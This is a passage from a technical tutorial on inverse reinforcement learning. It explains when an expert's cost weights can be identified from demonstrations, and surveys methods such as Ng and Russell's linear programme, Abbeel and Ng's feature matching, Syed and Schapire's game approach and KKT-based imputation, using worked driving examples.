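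As with the three lane indicators earlier, requiring the weights to sum to one does not remove the ambiguity if β is unknown. The pairs become (0.75, 0.25) with β = 4 and (1, 0) with β = 2.

We can replace the right-lane indicator with a feature that is 1 whenever the driver switches lanes. The weight on being in the left lane is a, and the weight on switching is b. Staying in the right lane has cost 0, so a matching shaping term must have q = 0. From the other entries, a = −0.1p and b = 0.9p, so switching out of the left lane would have cost a + b = 0.8p. But the table entry for that action is −p, and the two are equal only if p = 0, so the new features pass the test.

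Suppose that a, b and β all equal 1. The driver then switches lanes on 60.4% of steps in the left lane and 8.1% of steps in the right. The observer can find the weights from these rates. Let D be the soft value of the left lane minus that of the right. The log odds of switching are −b + 0.9D in the left lane and −b − 0.9D in the right, and the observed rates give 0.42 and −2.42 for these. Adding the two equations removes D and gives −2b = −2, so b = 1. Subtracting them gives D ≈ 1.58, and putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives a = 1.

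With the two lane indicators, switching had no cost of its own, so the two log odds were always equal and opposite. The observer therefore learned nothing new from the driver's frequencies in the second lane.

The test also limits the number of features. In the earlier case of 400 costs and a potential with 100 values, at most 300 independent features can pass. Most lists are far shorter than this, but the two lane indicators show that even a list well within the limit can fail if it contains the wrong features. (In that example the limit is two.)

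### Features that cancel along the way

Progress towards the destination is a natural feature for a route planner, but its weight may be impossible to learn without discounting. Suppose two routes lead to an office 10 km away. On the first, the distance remaining falls from 10 to 6, 3 and 0, so the progress at each step is 4, 3 and 3. On the second, the driver heads away from the office before joining a motorway, and the distance goes from 10 to 12, 7 and 0, so the progress is −2, 5 and 7. Both routes have a total progress of 10.

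The sum telescopes, so every route with the same start and end has this total. A weight on progress therefore adds the same amount to the cost of each of these routes and doesn't affect which one the driver chooses. The feature is a shaping term whose potential is the distance remaining, up to a change of sign. Its weight could affect only choices between destinations at different distances from the office.

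Discounting breaks the exact cancellation because earlier progress counts for more. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 9.13 and 8.17, a difference of 0.96. At 0.99, the difference shrinks to 0.10, so the observer must detect a much smaller effect on the driver's choices.

### Experts who obey limits

The shaping test assumes that the observer knows about any rules the expert must follow. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions whose costs differ by 2. At β = 1, a softmin agent takes the lower-cost action 88% of the time. If a rule limits that action to at most 75% of the time, the agent takes it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the rule infers a cost difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who knows about it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1.

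The test therefore has an additional column for each limit. An experiment used a grid of 36 cells, with two rules limiting how often the expert could enter two rectangular areas. The learner saw exactly how often the expert visited each cell and took each action, then had to predict what the expert would do without the rules. The error in the following table is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true frequencies, and is at most 2.

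| Features | Learner knows the rules | Learner ignores the rules |
|---|---|---|
| One for each of the 20 boundary cells | 0.00000013 | 0.24 |
| One for each of the 36 cells | 0.021 | 0.28 |

The set of 20 features passes the test, but the set of 36, which has one for every cell, does not. With the larger set, the learner can build a cost that is high throughout a forbidden area, so it cannot distinguish an expert who dislikes the area from one who is obeying a rule. Still, failing the test led to a much smaller error here than ignoring the rules did. The smaller set could also represent the expert's true reward, an advantage that an engineer working with real data could not be sure of having.

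The result also depends on the form of the expert's randomness. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour repeat the two-action example without the rule, but replace the softmin agent's bonus with a quadratic penalty on the choice probabilities. The expert then always takes the lower-cost action. Raising the cost of the other action doesn't change the expert's behavior, so the observer again gets only a lower limit on the cost difference.

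### Watching the expert in two settings

An observer who cannot find suitable features can look for more varied demonstrations, such as those from drivers who face different transition dynamics or discount the future more heavily. These drivers will respond differently to potential shaping.

If cruising costs 0, the choices of the driver behind the lorry, at β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, imply only that

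10 × staying − overtaking = 5,

which holds for the true costs of 1 and 5 but also for 0.4 and −1. Now suppose a less patient driver has the same true costs but a discount factor of 0.5. This driver overtakes on only about 5% of steps, which implies that

2 × staying − overtaking = −3.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 8 × staying = 8, so staying costs 1 and overtaking costs 5. If the costs had been 0.4 and −1, the second driver would have overtaken 67% of the time.

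Demonstrations on a different road can also determine the weights. In the long convoy, the driver ends up behind a lorry whether or not he overtakes, so the odds of overtaking depend only on the immediate costs. The original driver overtakes about 2% of the time there, so overtaking costs 4 more than staying. Together with the first equation, this again gives weights of 1 and 5.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Two softmin experts with the same cost, but with different discount factors or transition probabilities, determine the cost up to a constant if their environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that no cost change other than a constant is a shaping term in both environments. (The lorry example avoided the constant by fixing the cost of cruising at 0.)

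That definition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) replaces it with a rank test. The unknowns are the soft values of the S states in each of the two environments, 2S in total. Each state-action pair gives one equation, because both experts must have the same cost for it. The constant always leaves one degree of freedom, so the observer can recover the cost up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2S − 1.

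Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. The rank test also passed in a more regular environment, a grid of 100 cells. The two experts had the same discount factor, but a random move replaced the intended one 20% of the time for one expert and 40% for the other. From these experts, they recovered the reward up to a constant. The test also passed when the experts had the same transition probabilities and different discount factors.

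Two discount factors are enough only if the actions also have effects as varied as those needed to learn a state-only cost from a single expert. In the extreme case where the driver's actions had no effect on what happened next, a more patient driver would behave exactly like a less patient one.

The test extends to costs built from features. If the features are linearly independent and no weighted sum of them is constant, a rank of 2S + d determines all d weights exactly. Here too, the observer needs to know β.

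Finding two experts with the same cost function may be the hardest requirement to meet. Two drivers who differ in patience probably also differ in how much they mind tailgating, and the equations would then combine their preferences into a cost function that neither has. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt as the environment changes. For a driver, this could mean comparing how they drive on a road before and after it gains another lane. Assuming that one person's cost function stays the same over a few weeks seems safer than assuming that two people share one.

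### Deadlines

A deadline can give the observer the same kind of variety with only one expert. Suppose the driver behind the lorry is about to leave the motorway, and costs after the exit don't count. On the last step only the immediate costs matter, so the driver overtakes 1.8% of the time. One step earlier, with a discount factor of 0.9, the driver overtakes 4.2% of the time. The rate on the last step determines the difference between the costs of overtaking and staying. The earlier rate also depends on the cost of spending one more step behind the lorry, so the two rates together determine both costs if cruising costs 0.

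Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations determine the cost function up to a constant if the cost of each action stays the same over time, the observer knows the final cost, and the environment meets two conditions. The expert must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and different sequences of actions must vary enough in how much time they spend in each state. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the expert can stay in its starting state and has time to reach every other state. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) also uses linear algebra to characterise when costs can be identified for softmin agents with a finite horizon, including costs built from features.

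The observer must know how much time the expert thinks is left. A driver who plans to take the next exit and one who plans to stay on the motorway for an hour may look the same to the observer, and averaging their behaviour would remove the variation the method relies on.

### What other settings cannot reveal

Some costs do not affect behaviour in any setting. A driver may hate rain but cannot change the weather, so adding a cost to every rainy step raises the expected total by the same amount for all policies, whatever the discount factor and however often it rains. Rolland and colleagues therefore prove that no number of experts is enough to recover the full cost if the state contains an exogenous variable, meaning one that evolves independently of the expert's actions and of the other variables. Economic models often contain such variables, including stock prices and customer demand.

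Features can help because the observer can leave out the part of the cost that cannot be learned. For example, it may be possible to learn a weight on overtaking in the rain, though not on rain alone. Rolland and colleagues show the effect in a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest and cannot influence its productivity, which varies at random. With 400 states and two environments, the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to recover an arbitrary reward. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, none of which depends on productivity alone. The rank of the extended test was 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so all three weights were identified.

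An observer who wants only to predict behaviour may not need to identify the cost. For example, every possible cost for rain gives the same predictions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that an observer who wants a guarantee for all nearby transition probabilities, and for any limits on behaviour, must know the cost up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker test for a single new environment, which is met if watching another expert there would not narrow down the cost any further.

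Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent one cell in a random direction at each step. Each expert faced a different wind distribution. The learner never identified the reward, but experts beyond the fourth gave no further information. A policy trained on the learned reward was then optimal under new wind distributions. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

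Other people can be part of the environment too. Suppose a driver decides whether to merge in front of another car. Merging costs 0 if the other car gives way and 10 if it does not, and the other car gives way 80% of the time. A driver who minimises expected cost responds only to the average, which is 2, and would behave the same way if the costs were 1 and 6, which also average 2. If the other car starts giving way only half the time, the averages become 5 and 3.5, and an observer can use the driver's choices to tell the two sets of costs apart. In a strategic game, where each player responds to the others, an observer may therefore need to see the other players change their behaviour before learning what one player wants. However, whatever made the others change may also have changed that player's costs.

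### Letting the observer choose the settings

Amin and Singh consider an observer who can set up the environments, such as a psychologist who designs mazes for a mouse. The expert minimises its cost exactly, so each experiment gives inequalities, as the menus did at the start. A cost remains possible if it satisfies the inequalities from every experiment, and a new environment helps if it excludes some of the remaining costs.

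Amin and Singh show that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities can recover a cost that depends only on the state, up to shift and scale, with a logarithmic number of experiments. Repeated halving shows why so few can be enough. Suppose the observer knows the best and worst states and gives them costs of 0 and 1. To find another state's cost, the observer lets the agent choose between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability 0.5 and to the best state otherwise. If the agent stays, the state's cost is at most 0.5, and the next gamble uses a probability of 0.25. Each later gamble halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow the cost to within a thousandth. The observer can test all the intermediate states in the same ten environments, because a policy includes a choice for every state.

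For an observer who must choose from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that always picks the experiment expected to give the most information next. They prove that this rule is within logarithmic factors of the best possible strategy. Cao and colleagues describe Amin and Singh's paper and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) as recovering the reward up to shift and scale in suitably chosen environments. Their own result needs only two environments and recovers the reward up to a shift alone, but it requires the choice frequencies of a softmin expert with a known β.

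These experiments also rely on the subject behaving as it normally would. A mouse may spend its first hours in a new maze exploring, and an observer who treated those movements as optimal would derive false inequalities from them.

### Rank tests with estimated data

A rank test either passes or fails, but observers almost always have to apply it to estimates. Suppose two drivers have the same discount factor and use the same road. The second driver adds no information, so the test would fail if it used the exact transition probabilities. If the observer estimates these probabilities separately from each driver's trips, the two estimates will differ slightly by chance. The test may then pass because the estimates appear to describe two different roads, and the observer would calculate a cost from the noise.

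Rolland and colleagues therefore require a margin. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it responds to different directions, and a zero means that it cannot detect changes in one of them. In the test for two experts, the smallest is always zero because of the undetectable constant. If each estimated transition matrix has an error of at most ε, and there are A actions, the conclusion is safe when the second-smallest singular value exceeds

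ε √(2A) × the larger discount factor.

With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

Guaranteeing such a small error can take a lot of data. For 100 states and four actions, the formula that Rolland and colleagues give requires about 450 million samples for an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound, so a real problem may need far fewer samples, particularly if each action can lead to only a few states. But an observer with a few hundred trips should not rely much on a rank calculated from them.

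Demonstrations can correctly pass the test and still be of little use if the two settings are very similar. In the lorry example, if the second driver's discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the second equation becomes 9.09 × staying − overtaking = 4.09. If the observer's estimate of the right-hand side is then 0.1 too low, the calculated costs of staying and overtaking become 1.11 and 6.1 instead of 1 and 5. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same error would give 1.01 and 5.1. Cao and colleagues recommend checking that the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest is not too large.

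The recovery matrix has a similar problem. Noise usually raises its rank to r + n, so no weights fit exactly. Jin and colleagues instead compare its two smallest singular values and accept the weights once the second smallest is at least 100 times the smallest, which means one direction fits the data far better than any other. They tested this on a simulated two-joint robot arm whose cost was 0.6 times the squared torque at one joint plus 0.4 times the squared torque at the other. In principle, three of the movement's 2,000 time steps could be enough to recover the weights, but with noise the method needed many more.

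| Features in the list | Standard deviation of the noise | Average steps needed | Average relative error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00001 | 65 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 101 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 289 | 0.0010 |
| 6 (4 irrelevant) | 0.0001 | 414 | 0.0032 |

The error did not grow with the noise because the method waited for more data before accepting an answer. Adding four irrelevant features quadrupled the wait and roughly doubled the error, which was still only about 0.3%. These results are encouraging, but the arm followed an optimal trajectory for a cost that the listed features could represent exactly. A person reaching for a cup may deviate from the optimum in ways that don't average out like random noise, so more data would not remove the resulting error.

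## How are the weights computed if the expert is assumed to choose optimally?

If the expert minimises cost exactly, their choices are usually consistent with a range of weights, so an algorithm needs a further rule to pick one set. Researchers have tried several rules, and some stopped trying to recover the expert's own weights because a good imitation does not require them.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

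The method that Ng and Russell proposed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the expert's whole policy π, meaning what the expert would do in every state. Let μ(x,u) be the discounted feature totals that follow if the expert takes action u once in state x and then returns to its usual policy. The policy is optimal exactly when no such one-off deviation lowers the cost:

c·μ(x,u) ≥ c·μ(x,π(x)) for every state x and action u.

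Checking one-off deviations is enough, because if any other policy had a lower cost, at least one of these deviations would lower the cost on its own. The observer knows the policy, so the totals are fixed numbers and each condition is a linear inequality in the weights. A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 300 such inequalities. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the original version, in which the reward depends only on the state. All actions in a state then earn the same immediate reward, so the inequalities compare only the states that the actions lead to.

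The zero cost satisfies every inequality, so Ng and Russell look for a cost under which the expert's actions are clearly better than the alternatives. In each state, they measure this by the cost of the second-best action minus the cost of the expert's action, which Cevher calls the value margin in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*. The programme maximises the sum of the margins minus an L1 penalty κ(|c₁| + … + |cₖ|). Doubling the weights would double the margins, so the programme also limits the size of each weight.

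The three menus from the previous section show what such a programme returns. There the driver chose C over A and B, E over D, and F over G. With weight c₁ on closeness and c₂ on slowness, the margins are

0.3c₁ − 0.4c₂, 0.3c₁ − 0.6c₂ and 0.4c₂ − 0.1c₁,

which add up to 0.5c₁ − 0.6c₂. If neither weight can exceed 1 in size and no margin can be negative, the best weights are 1 and 0.25. Divided by their sum, they become 0.8 and 0.2, while the driver's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

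The choices allow a range from 0.67 to 0.8, and the solution lies at one end of it. This is typical, because a linear programme always has a solution at a corner of its permitted region. Here, maximising the total margin reduces the third margin to zero, so F and G cost the same and the learned weights don't explain why the driver took F.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the L1 penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and that raising κ makes the learned reward simpler. In the menu example, however, the weights stay at 1 and 0.25 for every κ below 0.28 and drop to zero above that. An engineer therefore has to try several values of κ and discard those that bring back the zero cost.

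The method gives no evidence that its weights are the expert's, and real drivers have no reason to hold preferences that make their second choice as unattractive as possible. Its practical advantage is that the problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the global optimum. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, point out that most later approaches solve non-convex problems, which is a drawback where robustness and reproducibility matter. They return to Ng and Russell's formulation and rewrite it for CVXPY, a language for specifying convex problems.

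### Matching the expert's feature expectations

An observer rarely knows what the expert would do in every state. Abbeel and Ng need only the expert's feature expectations, which the observer can estimate from demonstrations, and a way to solve the forward problem for any given weights. Their max-margin method works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert's cost is below that of every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t. The weights may have any signs, but their squares must sum to at most one.
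3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the problem a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here the expert's feature expectations form one group, and those of the learner's policies form the other. The limit on the squared weights is not linear, so the step requires a quadratic programme instead of a linear one.

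Abbeel and Ng's projection method replaces step 2 with simple arithmetic. Suppose a driver has only three deterministic policies, with these discounted totals:

| Policy | Closeness | Slowness |
|---|---|---|
| Tailgate | 8 | 4 |
| Crawl | 2 | 10 |
| Steady | 3 | 5 |
| Expert's behaviour | 4 | 6 |

The learner can also mix policies by choosing one at random at the start and following it throughout. For example, an equal mixture of Tailgate and Crawl has average totals of (5, 7).

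Suppose the learner starts with Tailgate. The weights are the learner's totals minus the expert's, or (4, −2). Under these weights Tailgate costs 24, Steady 2 and Crawl −12, so the learner adds Crawl. The point closest to the expert on the line between Tailgate and Crawl is the equal mixture, (5, 7). This gives new weights of (1, 1), under which Steady has the lowest cost, 8, compared with 12 for the other two. The line from (5, 7) to Steady's (3, 5) passes through the expert's totals, (4, 6), so the learner matches them exactly by playing Tailgate a quarter of the time, Crawl a quarter and Steady half.

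Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the learner's cost is close to the expert's follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The difference in cost, c·(μ(learner) − μ(expert)), is at most the length of the weight vector c times the distance between the two sets of feature totals. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most one, that length is at most one, so the difference in cost is no greater than the distance.

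The argument holds for all such weights, so matching the expert's behaviour is no evidence of which weights the expert has. In the example, the method used weights of (4, −2) and then (1, 1), and the final difference was (0, 0). It would have taken the same steps whatever the driver cared about, because the weights only give the direction from the learner's current behaviour towards the expert's.

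### How well matching works in practice

Abbeel and Ng prove that both methods stop after at most a number of iterations of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

They also bound how many demonstrations are enough. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and feature totals of up to 10, their formula shows that about 19,000 trajectories are enough, even in the worst case, to get within 1 of the expert's cost with 95% confidence. In their grid experiments, the learner came close to the expert after a few trajectories, while a learner that copied the expert's action in familiar states and acted at random elsewhere needed far more.

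The driving experiment used a single trajectory, recorded while one of the researchers drove for two minutes in a simulator. The car moved faster than all the others and could change lanes or leave the road. The 15 features recorded the car's lane, including the verge on each side, and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The researcher demonstrated five driving styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. For each style, the max-margin or projection method ran for 30 iterations, and a person then inspected the resulting policies and chose one. The table gives the feature expectations for collisions and for driving in the right lane, and the learned weights with their signs reversed to turn rewards into costs.

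| Style | Collisions: expert, learner | Cost weight on collisions | Right lane: expert, learner | Cost weight on right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0, 0.0001 | 0.077 | 0.60, 0.60 | −0.032 |
| Nasty (hits cars) | 0.117, 0.133 | −0.234 | 0.47, 0.58 | −0.058 |
| Right lane, nice | 0, 0 | 0.106 | 0.71, 0.74 | −0.093 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.060, 0.057 | −0.108 | 0.29, 0.27 | −0.059 |
| Middle lane | 0.060, 0.054 | −0.009 | 0, 0 | 0.510 |

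The learner reproduced every style, at least roughly. Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory guarantees nothing about them. The signs of the collision weights fit the styles, but the weights for the middle-lane driver are harder to believe. They put a cost of 0.51 on the right lane and 0.28 on the left, but only about 0.01 on leaving the road on either side. These weights seem to imply that the driver would much rather drive on the grass than in the right lane. A two-minute demonstration spent entirely in the middle lane can't support such a preference. The learner still copied the lane choice perfectly.

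In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) recognised that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a convex function over a convex set. They then applied a known improvement to that algorithm, which removes weight from policies added in earlier iterations that no longer help. With this improvement, halving ε adds only a fixed number of iterations to the bound, instead of roughly quadrupling it.

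### A game against the worst weights

Matching also copies the expert's mistakes. In the example, Steady has totals of (3, 5) and the expert (4, 6). If neither closeness nor slowness is ever desirable, the weights lie on the simplex, and with weight w on closeness the two costs are

Steady: 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w

Expert: 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w.

Steady's cost is exactly 1 lower than the expert's for every w. A learner that knows only the signs of the weights can therefore beat the expert. The projection method instead mixes in Tailgate and Crawl to reproduce the expert's higher totals.

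In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned this observation into a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a policy or a mixture of policies, and an opponent chooses weights on the simplex. The learner tries to maximise its saving relative to the expert, and the opponent tries to minimise it:

v* = max over policies, min over weights, of c·μ(expert) − c·μ(learner).

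The saving is linear in the weights, so the opponent can always minimize it by putting all the weight on one feature. The game's value v* is therefore the largest saving that the learner can guarantee on every feature at once. In the example, v* is 1, and the learner achieves it by playing Steady.

The value can't be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent must choose its weights before the learner moves. The learner can then play the optimal policy for those weights, whose cost is no higher than the expert's.

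The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so writing out the whole game is out of the question. Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm, which needs only one policy at a time. It starts with equal weights and finds the optimal policy for them. It then multiplies each weight by

β^[((1 − γ) × saving on that feature + 2)/4], where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T))

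and T is the planned number of rounds. (This β is a step size and has nothing to do with the inverse temperature.) After rescaling the weights to sum to one, it repeats the process. Because β is below 1, a feature on which the learner saved little gains weight relative to the others. With γ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, a round of Crawl, which saves 2 on closeness but loses 4 on slowness, would change equal weights to about 0.496 and 0.504. At the end the learner mixes the policies from all the rounds equally.

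The final weights are the ones the opponent chooses, not the expert's own weights. In the example, equal weights make Steady the lowest-cost policy. Steady saves 1 on both features, so the weights stay at their starting values of 0.5 and 0.5. Any closeness weight from 1/6 to 5/6 would be equally good for the opponent, since the learner can't save more than 1 under any of them. Zahavy and colleagues give this lack of a unique solution as a reason why convex methods that search for the weights have not converged as fast as their own method, which searches for a policy.

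The number of rounds needed is proportional to ln k/((1 − γ)²ε²). Increasing the number of features k from 2 to 64 multiplies the number of rounds by 6, but multiplies the k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound by 192. Zahavy and colleagues note that the game approach can't improve on the 1/ε² term, so their version of the projection method should be faster when the learner needs very high accuracy.

Syed and Schapire compared the methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, and the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

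| Expert and learner | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The comparison is slightly unfair because only the game method knew that speed was good and collisions were bad. It also shows a drawback of guarding against every set of weights. After watching the fast expert, the learner still crashed every two seconds, presumably because slowing down would have made it do worse than the expert if only speed mattered.

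A policy that seems better than the expert's can be worse if the assumed sign of a weight is wrong. Suppose the expert actually enjoys driving slowly and has weights of 0.5 on closeness and −1 on slowness. The expert's behaviour then costs −4 and Steady costs −3.5, so Steady is worse. When the sign of a feature is in doubt, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negation. Lowering one then raises the other by the same amount, so the game's value is zero and the learner imitates the expert.

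### Solving the game in one step

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replaced the rounds with a single linear programme. Its unknowns are the occupancies y(x,u), the expected discounted number of times that the learner takes action u in state x. Every policy satisfies the flow equations

Σᵤ y(x,u) = (probability of starting in x) + γ × (expected flow into x from all states),

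and every non-negative solution of these equations corresponds to a policy. The feature totals are linear in the occupancies. The programme can therefore look for the occupancies that make the smallest saving on any feature as large as possible. Dividing y(x,u) by the total for state x gives the probability of taking action u there, so the learner gets one ordinary policy instead of a mixture.

The feature weights appear only as the multipliers on the savings constraints, not among the unknowns. These multipliers are non-negative and sum to one, and they are again the opponent's weights.

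On a grid of 48 by 48 cells with 2,304 features, the linear programme took 11 seconds to come within 5% of the expert's value, while the fastest version of the multiplicative method took almost 19 minutes. The programme did worse than the multiplicative method when the expert was far from optimal. In one driving test, the expert was good only at avoiding collisions. Averaged over 10,000 random sets of true weights, the expert earned a reward of 6.32, compared with 7.26 for the linear programme and 8.76 for the multiplicative method.

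Syed and colleagues attribute the gap to ties. If the expert already drives at top speed, the learner can't save anything on speed, so the smallest saving is zero even for a policy that avoids every collision. The programme therefore rates that policy no higher than one that only equals the expert. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, later proved that under certain technical conditions multiplicative updates find strategies that also take advantage of an opponent's weaknesses. In this game, the true weights are the opponent's strategy, and that strategy is weak whenever they are not the worst possible weights for the learner.

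### Minimising violations of the optimality conditions

When the expert can adjust its action continuously, the observer can work directly with the equations that an optimal action satisfies. Suppose the expert chooses u to minimise C(u) while keeping g(u) at or below zero. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions require a number λ, called a multiplier, such that

- g(u) ≤ 0, so the action obeys the limit;
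- λ ≥ 0;
- λg(u) = 0, so λ is zero unless the action is right at the limit;
- C′(u) + λg′(u) = 0, so any remaining wish to change the action is one that the limit blocks.

If C and g are convex, then under mild technical conditions an action is optimal exactly when such a λ exists. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier.

Suppose a driver chooses a speed u when the surrounding traffic moves at speed p, both in tens of kilometres per hour. The cost is c₁(u − p)² for differing from the traffic plus c₂u² for fuel. Without a speed limit, the last condition is

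2c₁(u − p) + 2c₂u = 0.

The driver goes at 8 when the traffic goes at 10. If this speed is optimal, then −4c₁ + 16c₂ = 0, so c₁ is four times c₂ and the normalised weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

Suppose the road has a limit of 6 and the driver goes at exactly 6 in the same traffic. The condition becomes −8c₁ + 12c₂ + λ = 0. Since λ can be any non-negative number, the observer learns only that c₁ is at least 1.5 times c₂. An observer who overlooked the limit would set λ to zero and conclude that the weights were 0.6 and 0.4.

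Real choices rarely satisfy the conditions exactly. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011), therefore choose the weights and multipliers that minimise the total violation. The actions are known numbers, so the violations are linear in the unknowns and the whole problem is convex. Suppose the driver also goes at 3.5 when the traffic goes at 5, which on its own would imply weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The two violations are

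−4c₁ + 16c₂ and −3c₁ + 7c₂.

Both violations are zero when all the weights are zero, so without a normalisation the method would return a cost function that is zero everywhere. If the weights are required to sum to one, the violations are 16 − 20c₁ and 7 − 10c₁, and the sum of their squares is smallest at c₁ = 0.78.

The choice of normalisation now affects the answer. Fixing the fuel weight at 1 gives a ratio of 3.4, or 0.773 after rescaling, while fixing the traffic weight at 1 gives 0.782. If some weights fit the data exactly and the normalisation permits them, the normalisation affects only the scale on which the observer reports them. Otherwise, it also affects how the method trades one violation against another. The difference is tiny here but grows as the fit gets worse.

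Keshavarz and colleagues usually fix the weight on a part of the cost that they already know. In their model of a shopper, for example, the cost is the price paid minus the utility of the goods, and the price sets the scale because it is measured in money. They simulated 200 purchases of five products by a shopper whose true utility did not have the quadratic form they fitted. The model still predicted demand at new prices with an error of about 6%. In another test, they observed 100 steps of a complicated controller and imitated it with a simpler one. The simpler controller had an average cost of 173.4, compared with 173.0 for the original.

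In *Inverse KKT*, Englert and Toussaint apply the conditions to robots that learn to handle objects, where making and breaking contact limits the movement. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, their problem becomes a quadratic programme. In a longer version of the work, Englert, Vien and Toussaint also use the conditions to identify the relevant task spaces, meaning the quantities that matter for the task. Jin and colleagues' recovery matrix contains the same kind of equations, and Singh and colleagues start from similar ones when the expert's attitude to risk is unknown.

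Unlike the matching and game methods, these methods return the expert's weights if the demonstrations are optimal, the cost has the assumed form, and the equations have only one solution up to scale.

A small violation also doesn't guarantee that the observed action is close to the optimal one, because a nearly flat cost has a small slope everywhere. *Imputing a variational inequality function or a convex objective function* deals with noisy and missing data by minimising a weighted sum of the violation and the distance between the model's actions and the observed ones. The paper applies the method to delays on the Los Angeles road network.

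### When no weights make the expert optimal

The driver with totals of (4, 6) is not optimal under any weights except zero, because those totals lie inside the triangle formed by Tailgate, Crawl and Steady. Requiring the driver to be optimal, as Ng and Russell's inequalities do, would therefore leave only the zero cost. Matching and the game still work because neither needs an optimal expert.

An observer can still estimate weights by allowing violations of optimality and penalising them. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe such a soft penalty in Ng and Russell's version for continuous states. But one bad choice can change the estimated weights considerably. The driver's choices from the three menus imply a closeness weight between 0.67 and 0.8. Suppose the driver then mistakenly takes an option with closeness 0.6 and slowness 0.1 instead of one with closeness 0.1 and slowness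 0.6. This choice would be optimal only for a closeness weight of at most 0.5. The weight that minimises the total excess cost of all four choices is 0.57, which is further from the true 0.75 than any weight in the original range.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the observer sets a limit ε for each demonstrator on how far their behaviour may fall short of the optimum. Each limit defines a set of rewards through linear constraints, and the observer keeps the rewards that belong to every set. The scale of the rewards has to be fixed first, here by restricting them to the simplex, because otherwise any reward could meet any positive limit if it were divided by a large enough number.

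A poor demonstrator can be informative under this approach. Suppose the first three choices came from a careful driver with ε = 0 and the lapse came from a tired driver with the same weights. The lapse has a cost w − 0.5 higher than the better option. If the observer declares a limit of 0.25 for the tired driver, w can't exceed 0.75, and the range narrows from 0.67–0.8 to 0.67–0.75. With a limit of 0.3, the lapse adds no information. With a limit of 0.2, the range becomes 0.67–0.7, which excludes the true value of w.

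The paper proves that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. If the declared limits are correct and small, and some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally, the optimal policy is at least nearly optimal under every remaining reward. A second theorem covers the case where all the demonstrators are poor, provided that together they rule out each wrong reward. Constant rewards always remain in the set, so the paper selects the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be worse.

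In one experiment, each demonstrator in a maze-like grid knew about only one of 20 shortcuts. The researchers measured how far the optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. For a rival method that assumes softmin experts, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, though the researchers had fixed that method's inverse temperature at 1 for every demonstrator. They also trained a small language model on the work of five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75% when trained on all five.

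The declared limits are the weak point, as the tired driver example shows, because an observer who knew exactly how much a demonstrator's mistakes add to the cost would already know a good deal about the cost function. When the limits are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually, while checking how well the learned reward performs and whether the constraints still hold.

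## How are the weights estimated if the expert makes errors?

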